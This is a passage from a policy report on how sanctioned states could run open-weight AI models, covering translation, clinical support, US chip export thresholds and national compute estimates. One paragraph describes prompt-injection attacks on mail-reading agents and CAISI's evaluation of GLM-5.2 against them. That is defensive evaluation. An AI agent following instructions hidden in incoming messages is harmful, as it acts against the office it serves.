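The evidence is weaker for other languages. None of CAISI's nine benchmarks measures translation, and a model that reasons well in English may not write natural Persian. CAISI's overall estimates also draw on older results from MMMLU, a set of exam questions in 14 languages. These include Spanish and Korean, which helps somewhat in judging a model for Cuba or North Korea, but they do not include Persian or Russian. Developers' documents may not help either. NVIDIA's description of Kimi K3 lists the size and sources of the model's training data as undisclosed, so an Iranian ministry could not tell how much Persian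 the data contained.

The ministry could test this itself at little cost by having several models translate a few hundred pages that professionals have already translated, then asking bilingual teachers to mark all the translations without knowing which came from a person. If the results were weak, the ministry could adapt the best model to Persian. Models for translation and tutoring should usually be judged on how well they do the job rather than on how they compare with models elsewhere, because a textbook in good Persian is no less useful when pupils in another country have a slightly better one.

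### Clinical support

A trial in Nairobi gives the best reason to think that a published model could help a clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where some clinicians had a tool that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model from 2024.

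Epoch's index gives a late-2024 version of GPT-4o a score of 129, about 20 points below GLM-5.1. By 2025, even models that fit on a gaming graphics card had matched GPT-4o in conversation. On LMArena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, GPT-4o scored 1,343 and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 1,363, according to Epoch. So a clinic does not need the latest closed model to get help of this kind.

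Small models store fewer facts than large ones, which those scores don't show. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test that adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and leaves the score unchanged when the model abstains. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported scores of −42 for Qwen3.5 27B and −45 for Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5 scored −10, although both small models matched it on the general index. A small model can therefore reason well about a patient but give the wrong maximum dose for the drug.

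Larger open-weight models do better. Kimi K3 scored +18, up from +6 for the earlier K2.6. It answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 33%. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, rose from 39% to 51%. Those percentages have different bases, so it helps to work out what happens to 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
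|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 26 |

K3 makes about as many mistakes as its predecessor, K2.6, but gives many more right answers. When it answers, it is right about 63% of the time, against 56% for K2.6. The questions are deliberately obscure, so a nurse asking about common illnesses should see far fewer mistakes, but relying on the model's memory is still risky.

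The usual remedy is to have software look up the relevant page of the national drug list and give it to the model with the question, so that the model has to read the dose correctly rather than recall it. This suits small models particularly well, since they are good at reasoning over supplied text. A clinic that worked this way, with a clinician making the final decision, could plausibly pass the absolute test with hardware it already has. Without local trials, it would be reckless to assume the same of a small model answering patients directly in Persian.

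### Office and government work

American companies can buy any model they like, and many choose Chinese open-weight ones. The House Homeland Security Committee found these models in wide use across the American economy and attributed this to their low cost, customisability and near-frontier performance. The committee wants to reduce that use, so it has little reason to overstate the models' quality. Its chairmen concede in the foreword that foreign technology of this kind spreads because "it solves real problems for real customers".

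This is good evidence for the absolute reading. However, an office in Havana has to use the published model for both routine letters and difficult contracts, whereas an American company can use a cheap Chinese model for the letters and an expensive closed one for the contracts.

Much office work now involves agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as email, a calendar or a spreadsheet. Small open-weight models have made good progress on these tasks. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index of such tasks, compared with 46 for GPT-5 on its medium setting.

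Someone can attack an agent that reads incoming mail by hiding instructions in a message, hoping the agent will follow them. A tax office would receive many such messages. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked. When CAISI used software to devise new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. These results are reassuring enough for drafting and summarising, but an office should be slower to let the agent make payments.

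A government that runs the model on its own machines also doesn't have to send its citizens' records to a foreign provider, as it would with even the best hosted model. It may still worry that a foreign company's weights have a political slant or hidden flaws.

### Programming by agents

Published models have made their greatest commercial gains in programming, which is also where the remaining gap is easiest to see. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. A programmer in an excluded state who had no AI assistant two years ago can now download a very useful one.

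CAISI's PortBench results show how much better a competitor's assistant may be:

| Model | Weights | Hidden test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 80% |

The two open-weight models perform about as well as OpenAI's small, cheap model and far worse than its large one. Suppose the companies in Minsk and Warsaw each port a tool with 100 test cases, and their engineers repair the model's failures by hand. The Minsk engineers, using GLM-5.2, would have 58 failures to repair, while the Warsaw engineers, using GPT-5.5, would have 22. If every repair took the same time, the Minsk company would spend more than two and a half times as long on repairs, but it would still finish much sooner than without a model.

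Both sides now have newer models than the ones CAISI tested, and the Minsk company would do better with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its larger problem may be that agents multiply the demand for computation. Many engineers can share a machine if they only ask occasional questions, but one who leaves several agents working overnight uses as many tokens as a small office. The rival in Warsaw can rent as much capacity as it can pay for.

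## Which chips can run these models, and whether excluded states can get them

A clinic in Havana or a software company in Minsk needs a chip to run a downloaded model. No American regulation defines an "inference-grade" chip. Engineers judge a chip by what limits its speed on a particular job, while officials judge it mostly by its arithmetic speed, so they can rank the same chips quite differently.

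### What a chip needs for inference

To produce one token, a chip has to read from memory every weight that the model uses for that token. A model with 27 billion weights, all used for every token, takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, reads 1,792 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 1,792 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 133 tokens per second for a single user. At that speed it performs about 7 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of what it can do. A chip therefore needs enough memory to hold the model, and its memory bandwidth (how fast it can read) determines how quickly the model answers.

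A chip's arithmetic speed can matter little. Among Nvidia's data-centre chips, the H200 does 6.7 times as much arithmetic per second as the H20 but reads memory only 1.2 times as fast, so with this model a single user would get at most 356 tokens per second from the H200 and 296 from the H20.

The H200 is faster than the H20 when many people use the chip at once. The software can then read each weight once and apply it to everybody's next token, so twenty users need twenty times the arithmetic but hardly any more reading. On the same figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 18 simultaneous users and the H200 at about 100. Real software falls short of these limits, and long conversations take up additional memory, but the H200 keeps its advantage with many users. A clinic would barely notice which chip it had, but a ministry serving a whole country would need several times as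 many H20s as H200s.

Arithmetic speed also matters while the chip processes the question, a stage called prefill. All of the question's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on thousands of them at once. It then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode.

A model too large for one chip has to be spread over several, but the links between them don't have to be fast. If each chip holds some of the layers, it passes on only a short list of numbers for each token. Seven thousand numbers at 16 bits each would cross an ordinary one-gigabit office network in about a tenth of a millisecond. Splitting every layer across all the chips gives faster answers but needs faster links inside the machine. Training, however, requires chips to share corrections to all the weights at every step. For a model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro, those corrections come to 3.2 terabytes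 at 16 bits each, which would take seven hours to send over the same office network. Developers of frontier models need links thousands of times faster, as well as far more computing power.

At the 30% efficiency used earlier, ten thousand H20s with good links could complete a training run of V4-Pro's size in about nine months, while ten thousand H200s would need about six weeks.

### Huawei's pair of chips

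The Chinese company Huawei has separate chips for training and inference. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* describes the Ascend 950PR as optimised for inference, specifically prefill, and the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei planned to ship in the last quarter of 2026, as focused on training. Both use the same processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and differ mainly in their memory. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 4 terabytes per second, while the 950PR's memory is cheaper and less than half as fast.

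Prefill (processing the prompt) depends mostly on arithmetic, so the 950PR's slower memory has little effect on it. Decode (generating the answer) depends on memory bandwidth, and Huawei recommends the 950DT for this as well as for training. A country that wanted chips only to answer questions would therefore still have good reason to buy some 950DTs.

### The American thresholds

The American rule measures arithmetic, with two quantities that BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines.

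Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

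Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic silicon that uses three-dimensional transistors. Without a density test, a manufacturer could stay below a TPP limit by selling a powerful design as several small chips.

The rule puts chips into two classes:

- The upper class has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
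- The lower class has a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A chip not designed or marketed for data centres falls into either class only if its TPP is at least 4,800. The table shows the results of these tests for five Nvidia products, using the company's published speeds and approximate die sizes.

| Product | Sold for | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP | Density | Class |
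|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 16 GB | 960 | 3,600 | 9.5 | Neither |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 32 GB | 1,792 | 6,700 | 8.9 | Upper |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstations | 96 GB | 1,792 | 8,000 | 10.7 | Upper |
| H20 | Data centres | 96 GB | 4,000 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Neither |
| H200 | Data centres | 141 GB | 4,800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Upper |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China around these thresholds. Its TPP is just below 2,400 and its density just below 3.2, so it falls outside both classes. Neither class takes memory bandwidth into account, so Nvidia could reduce the chip's computing power and still give it faster memory than its gaming and workstation cards have. This made the H20 very good for inference, though poor for training. The US government responded in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20 as well, but changed its policy that summer.

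The RTX 5080 stays out of the upper class for a different reason, which is that Nvidia doesn't market it for data centres. If Nvidia did, the card's density would put it in that class. The exemption for gaming cards doesn't cover the RTX 5090 because its TPP exceeds 4,800, and Nvidia made a slower version for China with a TPP of about 4,750.

A rule based on arithmetic speed is a sensible start for someone who wants to restrict training but not inference. It still covers some hardware that would suit an ordinary hospital, such as the RTX PRO 6000. Two of these workstation cards could hold DeepSeek V4-Flash at 4 bits, and nobody would choose a pair of them to train a frontier model. Huawei's inference chip, the Ascend 950PR, is also over the threshold, with a TPP of 8,000 at its announced speed of about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

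### What each state may buy

The thresholds matter most for China. The other excluded states face restrictions that begin far below them.

Since January 2026 BIS has considered applications to send China and Macau chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, case by case. That range includes the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions:

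- China and Macau may receive no more than half as many units of a product as American customers have.
- American buyers must not have to wait longer because of the sales.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

China can apply for a chip with nearly seven times the computing power of the H20, though approval isn't automatic. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the other states under an American arms embargo, which include Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and North Korea.

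eCFR's *§ 746.8 Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* requires a licence to export anything on the Commerce Control List to either country. The list includes ordinary computers as well as military technology, and BIS's general policy is to refuse applications. Allied governments have committed to similar controls, so a Russian buyer can't simply order from Japan or Germany instead.

BIS reviews some licence applications case by case, including those for goods that meet humanitarian needs or may be necessary for health and safety, and it considers whether the sale would benefit the Russian or Belarusian government or defence sector. A hospital could seek an AI server on these grounds, but a server is not a medical device, and a public hospital is arguably part of the government. American law keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders can't easily find out how officials have treated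 such requests.

Exporters can also send some consumer devices to Belarus, Cuba and Russia without a licence, under eCFR's *§ 740.19 Consumer Communications Devices (CCD)*. PocketLaw's copy of the device list includes consumer computers and graphics cards that have no entry of their own on the control list. An RTX 5090 would not qualify, though a much weaker card might. BIS narrowed the exception for Russia and Belarus in June 2024, so it is now broader for Cuba. It is meant for individuals and independent organisations, so it may not cover Cuba's state-run hospitals and schools.

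No such exception applies to Iran. Under eCFR's *§ 746.7 Iran*, officials consider licence applications for humanitarian purposes and aviation safety case by case and generally refuse the rest. The Treasury separately lets people supply Iranians with personal computers, tablets and laptops for communication, to help them get around censorship. OFAC (2024) withdrew this permission for more powerful machines from June of that year. The limit is an "Adjusted Peak Performance" of one weighted teraflop, according to a copy of OFAC's guidance.

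That limit is a poor measure of how well a computer runs AI. It is based on arithmetic with 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for simulations, while language models run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Gaming laptops are slow at 64-bit arithmetic, so one that runs a small model quite well could fall below the limit. An Iranian student could perhaps lawfully receive such a laptop, but a university could not use the same permission to buy a rack of servers.

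North Korea is even worse off. BIS bars exporters from using licence exceptions for it unless a rule specifically allows them, and the consumer-device exception does not mention it. United Nations Security Council Resolution 2397, adopted in 2017, also prohibits all member states from sending it machinery and electrical equipment, including computers and chips. The resolution binds China, so North Korea has no lawful foreign supplier.

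For five of the six excluded states, American embargoes and export controls cover inference-grade chips, and mostly cover the servers that would hold them. The claim that denial withholds only the means to train frontier models is therefore wrong about the current rules for these countries, though a rule that narrow could be written.

This pattern is the reverse of what a narrow policy would produce. China is the only one of the six whose companies train models near the frontier, yet it can apply for H200s, while a Cuban hospital applying for one workstation card would ordinarily expect a refusal. Defenders of the embargoes can reply that they were never meant as AI policy. That explains the pattern, but it also means that nobody can cite them as an example of sparing ordinary uses of AI.

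### Renting chips in other countries

A country that can't import chips might rent time on chips in another country. American export controls did not prevent this until November 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore let a foreign customer use chips that nobody could lawfully ship to that customer's country.

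BIS largely closed this gap for big users on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in an arms-embargoed state or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The requirement does not cover the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

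Twelve million is a generous allowance for ordinary use. It equals about 760 H200s, enough to answer a great many questions, but they would take about 17 months to complete a training run the size of V4-Pro's. A narrow rule would probably limit quantity in a similar way.

The stated purpose is broader, though. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models, and lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. BIS evidently considers inference potentially harmful too.

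The threshold also doesn't help people whom other sanctions already shut out. The embargo on Iran still stops American cloud companies from serving customers there. According to Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race*, Russians have been able to rent very little since Western providers left. Providers can also cut off access to rented chips, just as they can with hosted models.

The November rule may also affect the supply of physical chips. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion to other countries unusually high. It exempts shipments to American-owned companies in those countries if the exporters report them. If the measure works, fewer chips will reach excluded states through third countries, and those that do will cost more. With renting also harder, an excluded state's AI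 services will depend more on the hardware it already has at home or can buy from China.

### What buyers can get in practice

Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, has been trying to buy chips from China. Its chief executive, German Gref, said during Vladimir Putin's visit to Beijing in 2026 that the bank hoped to run its GigaChat model on Chinese processors. Gref did not name a chip, but Tom's Hardware considers Huawei's Ascend 950 family the most likely candidate.

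Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, has committed $5.6 billion to orders for the 950PR, and Alibaba and Tencent also want large numbers. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of the chips in 2026. Its manufacturer, SMIC, has to discard many faulty chips and takes an estimated eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished processor, so output can't rise quickly. One per cent of the year's target, or 7,500 chips, would be valuable to Russia and a small loss to China. But Huawei would have to take them from Chinese buyers who are also short. The presidents' joint declaration in Beijing called for closer cooperation on AI but did not settle who would get the chips.

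How good Huawei's chips look depends on which Nvidia chips they are compared with. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Tom's Hardware rates Huawei's 950PR more favorably, placing it between Nvidia's H100 and H200 for inference. Both assessments could be right if Liang meant Nvidia's newer chips. The B200, from the generation after the H200, has a TPP of about 36,000, roughly four and a half times the 950PR's.

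Huawei says the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as the H20. Tom's Hardware regards that figure as unverifiable because it relies on 4-bit arithmetic, which the H20's hardware can't do directly.

A four-to-one ratio is less damaging for inference than it sounds, because each of the four weaker chips has its own memory and can run a separate copy of a small model without fast links to the others. The buyer still has to pay for more machines, electricity and maintenance, but finding four chips to buy is the larger problem. Liang also put China's total computing power at only 5% of America's and named production capacity as a constraint, so China has few chips to spare for other countries.

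Russia can't make its own substitutes for advanced AI chips soon. In January 2026 Sberbank bought 41.9% of Element, which produces roughly half of the country's microelectronics, for 27 billion roubles ($356 million), but Element makes parts for defence and industry, not AI chips. Russia's most advanced chipmaking plan aims for 65-nanometre technology by 2030, about 25 years behind the leaders. For now, Sberbank relies mainly on stockpiled Western chips and some Chinese ones.

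Traders still bring some Western chips into Russia through parallel imports, which means buying them in other countries and importing them without the manufacturer's consent. Mironenko reports that chips costing $30,000 to $40,000 elsewhere cost more in Russia because of extra logistics, but gives no figure for the mark-up. If it were 50%, for example, eight chips priced at $35,000 each elsewhere would cost $420,000 in Russia instead of $280,000. A large bank can afford that, but a regional hospital may well decide to use a gaming card and a smaller model instead.

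## How many chips a country would need

A hospital choosing between a gaming card and a data-centre chip first has to know whether the model will fit on the hardware, and then how many people it can serve. A ministry planning for a whole country has to answer the same questions on a larger scale.

### Whether the model fits

The rule for memory is:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory for each conversation

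At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte, so a 32-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB for its weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, would need 142 GB if all of them were stored at 4 bits. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, gives the actual size as about 160 GB. The file is larger because DeepSeek stores only the experts at 4 bits and the rest at 8.

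Working memory holds intermediate results for every token in the conversation, so the chip doesn't have to recalculate them each time it writes a new token. In a test that vLLM records, eight of Huawei's older Ascend 910B4 chips ran an 8-bit version of V4-Flash. The weights took about 42 GB on each chip, and the 18 GB left for working memory had room for 887,000 tokens, or roughly 220 conversations of 4,000 tokens. With a million tokens of text, V4-Flash uses 7% of the working memory that DeepSeek's previous model did, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

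A 16 GB workstation card is just too small for the 32-billion-parameter model, because the weights would fill it completely. *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* (Thomas, 2026) recommends a 24 GB card for models of that size. A 16 GB card could hold a 20-billion-parameter model with 6 GB free. V4-Flash would need at least eleven 16 GB cards.

Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits can determine whether it fits on a machine. V4-Flash takes about 280 GB at 8 bits, but eight Ascend cards with 32 GB each hold only 256 GB, so Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)* had to use larger cards. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* ran the 4-bit version on the eight 32 GB cards. That setup generated only 16 to 33 tokens per second with two requests at a time, which might be enough for a clinic.

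### How fast it answers

The maximum speed for a single user is memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token, so an RTX 5090, at 1,792 GB per second, can run the 32-billion-parameter model at no more than 112 tokens per second. V4-Flash is much larger but uses only 13 billion parameters per token, or 6.5 GB at 4 bits, so it could reach 276 tokens per second on a workstation card with the same bandwidth and enough memory.

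Real speeds are lower. Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* reports that V4-Flash, running on eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, generated 39 to 47 tokens per second for one user with two of the programs tested. A third program reached about 204 with speculative decoding, in which a small add-on guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. When the guesses are right, one reading of the weights yields several tokens.

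A machine whose graphics card has too little memory for V4-Flash can also run it by keeping most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is much slower. Thomas cites 18.5 tokens per second on one RTX 4090, a 24 GB gaming card. That is faster than most people read, but enough for only one person or a small team.

Serving many users at once raises a machine's total output, but mixture-of-experts models need more simultaneous users before the gain is large. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chip must read nearly the whole model to serve a large group. For V4-Flash, that means reading up to 142 GB per step instead of 6.5 GB, or 22 times as much. Total output still rises greatly with 500 users, but only slightly with ten.

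### DeepSeek's own service

DeepSeek reported the best-known figures for a large service in early 2025. Each node (a server with eight H800 chips) generated about 14,800 tokens per second, according to the copy of its statement in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the same rate as 1,850 tokens per second per chip. The model was R1 or its sibling V3, which each have 671 billion parameters and use 37 billion per token.

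Other engineers have since matched or beaten DeepSeek's throughput on similar chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 tokens per second on a node of eight H100s, with prompts of 2,000 tokens. vLLM later reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200, or 17,600 per node. DeepSeek's figure is therefore reasonable for planning, and perhaps a little low.

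The speed of nodes that only write answers doesn't account for the separate nodes DeepSeek uses to read questions. In one day, its whole service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using 227 nodes on average and 278 at peak. Counting all the nodes, the service wrote an average of about 8,600 tokens per second per node.

### A country of 90 million people

Suppose 20% of a country's 90 million people each receive 5,000 tokens of answers from an AI model every day. That is about 3,750 words per person, or ten fairly long replies.

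- Users: 90 million × 20% = 18 million.
- Daily output: 18 million × 5,000 = 90 billion tokens.
- Average rate: 90 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.04 million tokens per second.
- Peak rate, at three times the average: about 3.1 million tokens per second.
- Nodes to write the answers: 3.1 million ÷ 14,800 ≈ 210, or 1,700 chips.

At the lower rate of 8,600 output tokens per second per node, which accounts for reading the questions, meeting peak demand would take about 365 nodes, or 2,900 chips. That is modest, given that DeepSeek produced nearly twice as much text as this country would use with an average of about 1,800 chips running.

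The assumption that demand peaks at three times its average may also be too pessimistic. DeepSeek used only 1.2 times as many nodes at its busiest as it did on average. If the country's demand were as steady, it could manage with 1,200 chips.

The H800 is a restricted chip, with about the same total processing performance as the H200. The country would more plausibly have H20s, which Nvidia sold in China in large numbers, or Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

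The calculation for these chips has to count input tokens separately from output tokens. DeepSeek received 3.6 input tokens for every token it generated, mostly because each new message in a conversation is sent with all the earlier ones. It had saved the results for 56% of those input tokens, which left about 1.6 to process for each output token. At that ratio, the country would have to process 4.9 million input tokens per second at its peak.

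*Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of R1 on H20 chips at the Chinese company Ant Group. Each chip generated 714 tokens per second or processed about 2,060 input tokens per second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports 1,943 tokens per second for generation and 5,655 for input on the 910C.

| Chip | Chips to write answers | Chips to read questions | Total |
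|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 1,700 | 1,200 | 2,900 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,600 | 900 | 2,500 |
| H20 | 4,400 | 2,400 | 6,800 |

The H20's slow arithmetic limits its performance in such a busy service. Adding 10% for spares, the country would need about 7,500 chips. A country of ten million people, roughly Cuba's population, would need 750 before spares.

The 910C's result looks surprisingly good compared with Liang's four-to-one estimate for Huawei's chips. But Huawei helped tune the software, and the test's result depends on the assumption that 70% of the guesses in speculative decoding would be right. The test also used 160 chips connected by very fast links to generate the answers. A buyer who bought a few dozen 910Cs from different traders would probably not get the same speed.

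A better model would not raise the number of chips needed by much. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (August 2026) reported 4,670 output tokens per second from a node of eight H20s. That is only about a fifth less than R1's output, although V4-Pro is more than twice R1's size.

### Smaller cards and slower answers

A state without data-centre chips might try to build its service from workstation cards, and the number it needed would depend heavily on its choice of model. Helix's eight RTX PRO 6000s produced at most 947 tokens per second in total running V4-Flash. At that rate, meeting the national peak would take 3,300 such machines, or 26,000 cards. But Joshua8 AI's *vLLM v0.16.0 Delivers Up to 20% Higher Throughput on Blackwell GPUs* reports nearly 7,900 tokens per second from one of these cards, running a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.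 At that rate, about 400 cards could meet the peak. This was a small private test, and long conversations would lower the rate, but even at a quarter of it, 1,600 cards would be enough. It would therefore make sense to send most questions to a small model and keep the large one for those that need it.

A country could also save chips by generating answers more slowly. Each 910C generates 1,943 tokens per second in total when every user gets about 20 per second, but only 538 when every user gets 67. The faster speed would therefore require 3.6 times as many chips for generating answers, and would hardly benefit someone reading a reply on a phone.

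### When agents work for hours

The estimate of 5,000 tokens a day is for people who ask questions and read the answers, but reasoning models can generate far more text than users read. If ten questions a day each produce 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the daily output per user rises tenfold and the country needs about 46,000 H20s instead of 6,800. V4-Flash has a mode that skips this reasoning, and a country short of chips would probably make it the default for simple questions.

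Agents raise demand further. An agent that writes 20 tokens per second for seven hours produces about 500,000 tokens, a hundred times the basic allowance. If one user in ten, or 2% of the population, ran one agent throughout the working day, national token output would rise about tenfold.

Multiplying the chips by 10 and by 100 gives 68,000 and 680,000 H20s. These figures are too low, because agents process much more input for each token they write than a chat service does. At every step an agent rereads its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier steps. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* describes a test based on agents' work in which the average request has 64,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. Even if the software reuses 90% of the input, the model has to process 16 new input tokens for each token it writes, ten times as many as in DeepSeek's chat service.

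With that mixture of reading and writing, the same sum gives:

- Ten times the output: 44,000 H20s to write and 242,000 to read, or 286,000 in total.
- A hundred times the output: about 2.9 million H20s.

One H20 can serve about 2,700 people who chat but only six who keep an agent working all day. If 100,000 programmers each ran one agent, they would need 16,000 H20s, more than twice as many as the 18 million chat users would need.

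Alauda's tests on real hardware support the same conclusion. It ran V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910B3 chips with long, agent-style conversations. The chips handled 32,559 tokens per second in total, but only 231 of those were output tokens, or about 14 per second per chip. The test had only 32 users at a time, so a busier system should do somewhat better.

Long sessions also slow down text generation. On H20s running V4-Pro, LMSYS measured 703 output tokens per second per chip when the context was 4,000 tokens long and 177 when it was a million.

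Several changes could reduce these totals. V4-Flash does about a third as much arithmetic per token as R1, which might cut the 286,000 chips to 100,000. DeepSeek designed V4-Flash's successor for long-running agents, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claims substantially lower costs for them. Better software raised the output of LMSYS's H20s from 320 to 703 tokens per second per chip. Agents can also work at night, when few people are chatting, so they don't need capacity for three times their average demand. If demand were perfectly even, 5,300 H20s could serve the 100,000 programmers.

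An excluded state of 90 million people could plausibly collect the 7,500 H20s needed for the basic service through traders, or get the equivalent from China. It could hardly collect the 286,000 needed for the tenfold case without anyone noticing. The hundredfold case would require a million of Huawei's 950PRs, even if Huawei is right that each is 2.8 times as fast as an H20. That is more than Huawei planned to make for all its customers in 2026.

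### Electricity, staff and worn-out chips

Electricity for the basic service is a minor expense. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) puts the full demand of a B200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, at about 2.17 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads. One kilowatt is a reasonable allowance for an H20. At that rate, 6,800 chips draw 6.8 megawatts and use 60 gigawatt-hours a year, or 3.3 kilowatt-hours per user, which a kettle would use in under two hours. The hundredfold case would take 2.9 gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors.

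Skilled engineers can greatly reduce the number of chips a country needs, though they are harder to replace than electricity. In *Throughputmaxxing*, Finn ran V4-Flash on four Nvidia GH200 chips and got 5,856 tokens per second at close to the standard settings, then raised this to 17,634 by changing how the chips shared the work and fixing some of the software. A country whose staff could do the same would need about a third as many chips for the same output. Less skilled staff may struggle to get the system running at all. According to vLLM, one installation of V4-Flash on eight H100s worked with version 0.26.0 of its software but failed to start with 0.27.0.

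Chip failures matter more to a state that can't order replacements. DeepSeek spread each copy of its model over 144 chips for writing answers, so a single fault could disrupt all 144. Zhang and colleagues used groups of 16, partly to limit the damage from failures, and a country with few spares would be wise to do the same. Chips also wear out or become too inefficient to be worth running. If they last five years, a stock of 7,500 needs 1,500 replacements a year, so the state has to keep its supply route open for as long as it wants the service.

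For a rough idea of the full cost, Thomas uses $2 per chip-hour, the low end of what specialist cloud companies charged for H100s in mid-2026. An H20 ought to be cheaper, but smugglers' mark-ups and the country's own engineers would push the price back up. At $2, the costs for 18 million users are:

| Use | Output per user per day | H20s | Power | Cost per year | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
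| Questions and answers | 5,000 tokens | 6,800 | 7 MW | $120 million | $7 |
| Agents, 40 minutes a day | 50,000 tokens | 286,000 | 290 MW | $5 billion | $280 |
| Agents, seven hours a day | 500,000 tokens | 2.9 million | 2,900 MW | $50 billion | $2,800 |

Most governments could afford $7 a year for each user. A software company might pay $2,800 for an agent that saves an engineer several weeks of work, but very few countries could pay that for a fifth of their population, even if someone would sell them the chips.

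## What Russia, Iran and other excluded states have done

Among the excluded states that don't make leading models, Russia offers the clearest evidence that people use open-weight ones, because its cloud companies have released figures on which models their customers run. Iranian officials have announced a national AI platform but have shown much less of how it works in practice. The best-known estimates for Belarus, Cuba and Syria cover chatbots hosted on other people's servers and omit North Korea.

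### Chinese models on Russian clouds

Yandex, often called the Russian Google, sells businesses access to AI models through a platform named Yandex AI Studio. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), which relays a report in the business daily Kommersant, gives each model's share of the tokens that the platform processed in the first half of 2026:

| Models | Developer | Share of tokens |
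|---|---|---|
| Yandex's own | Yandex | 54% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 13.5% |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 7.5% |
| Others | Various | 3.8% |

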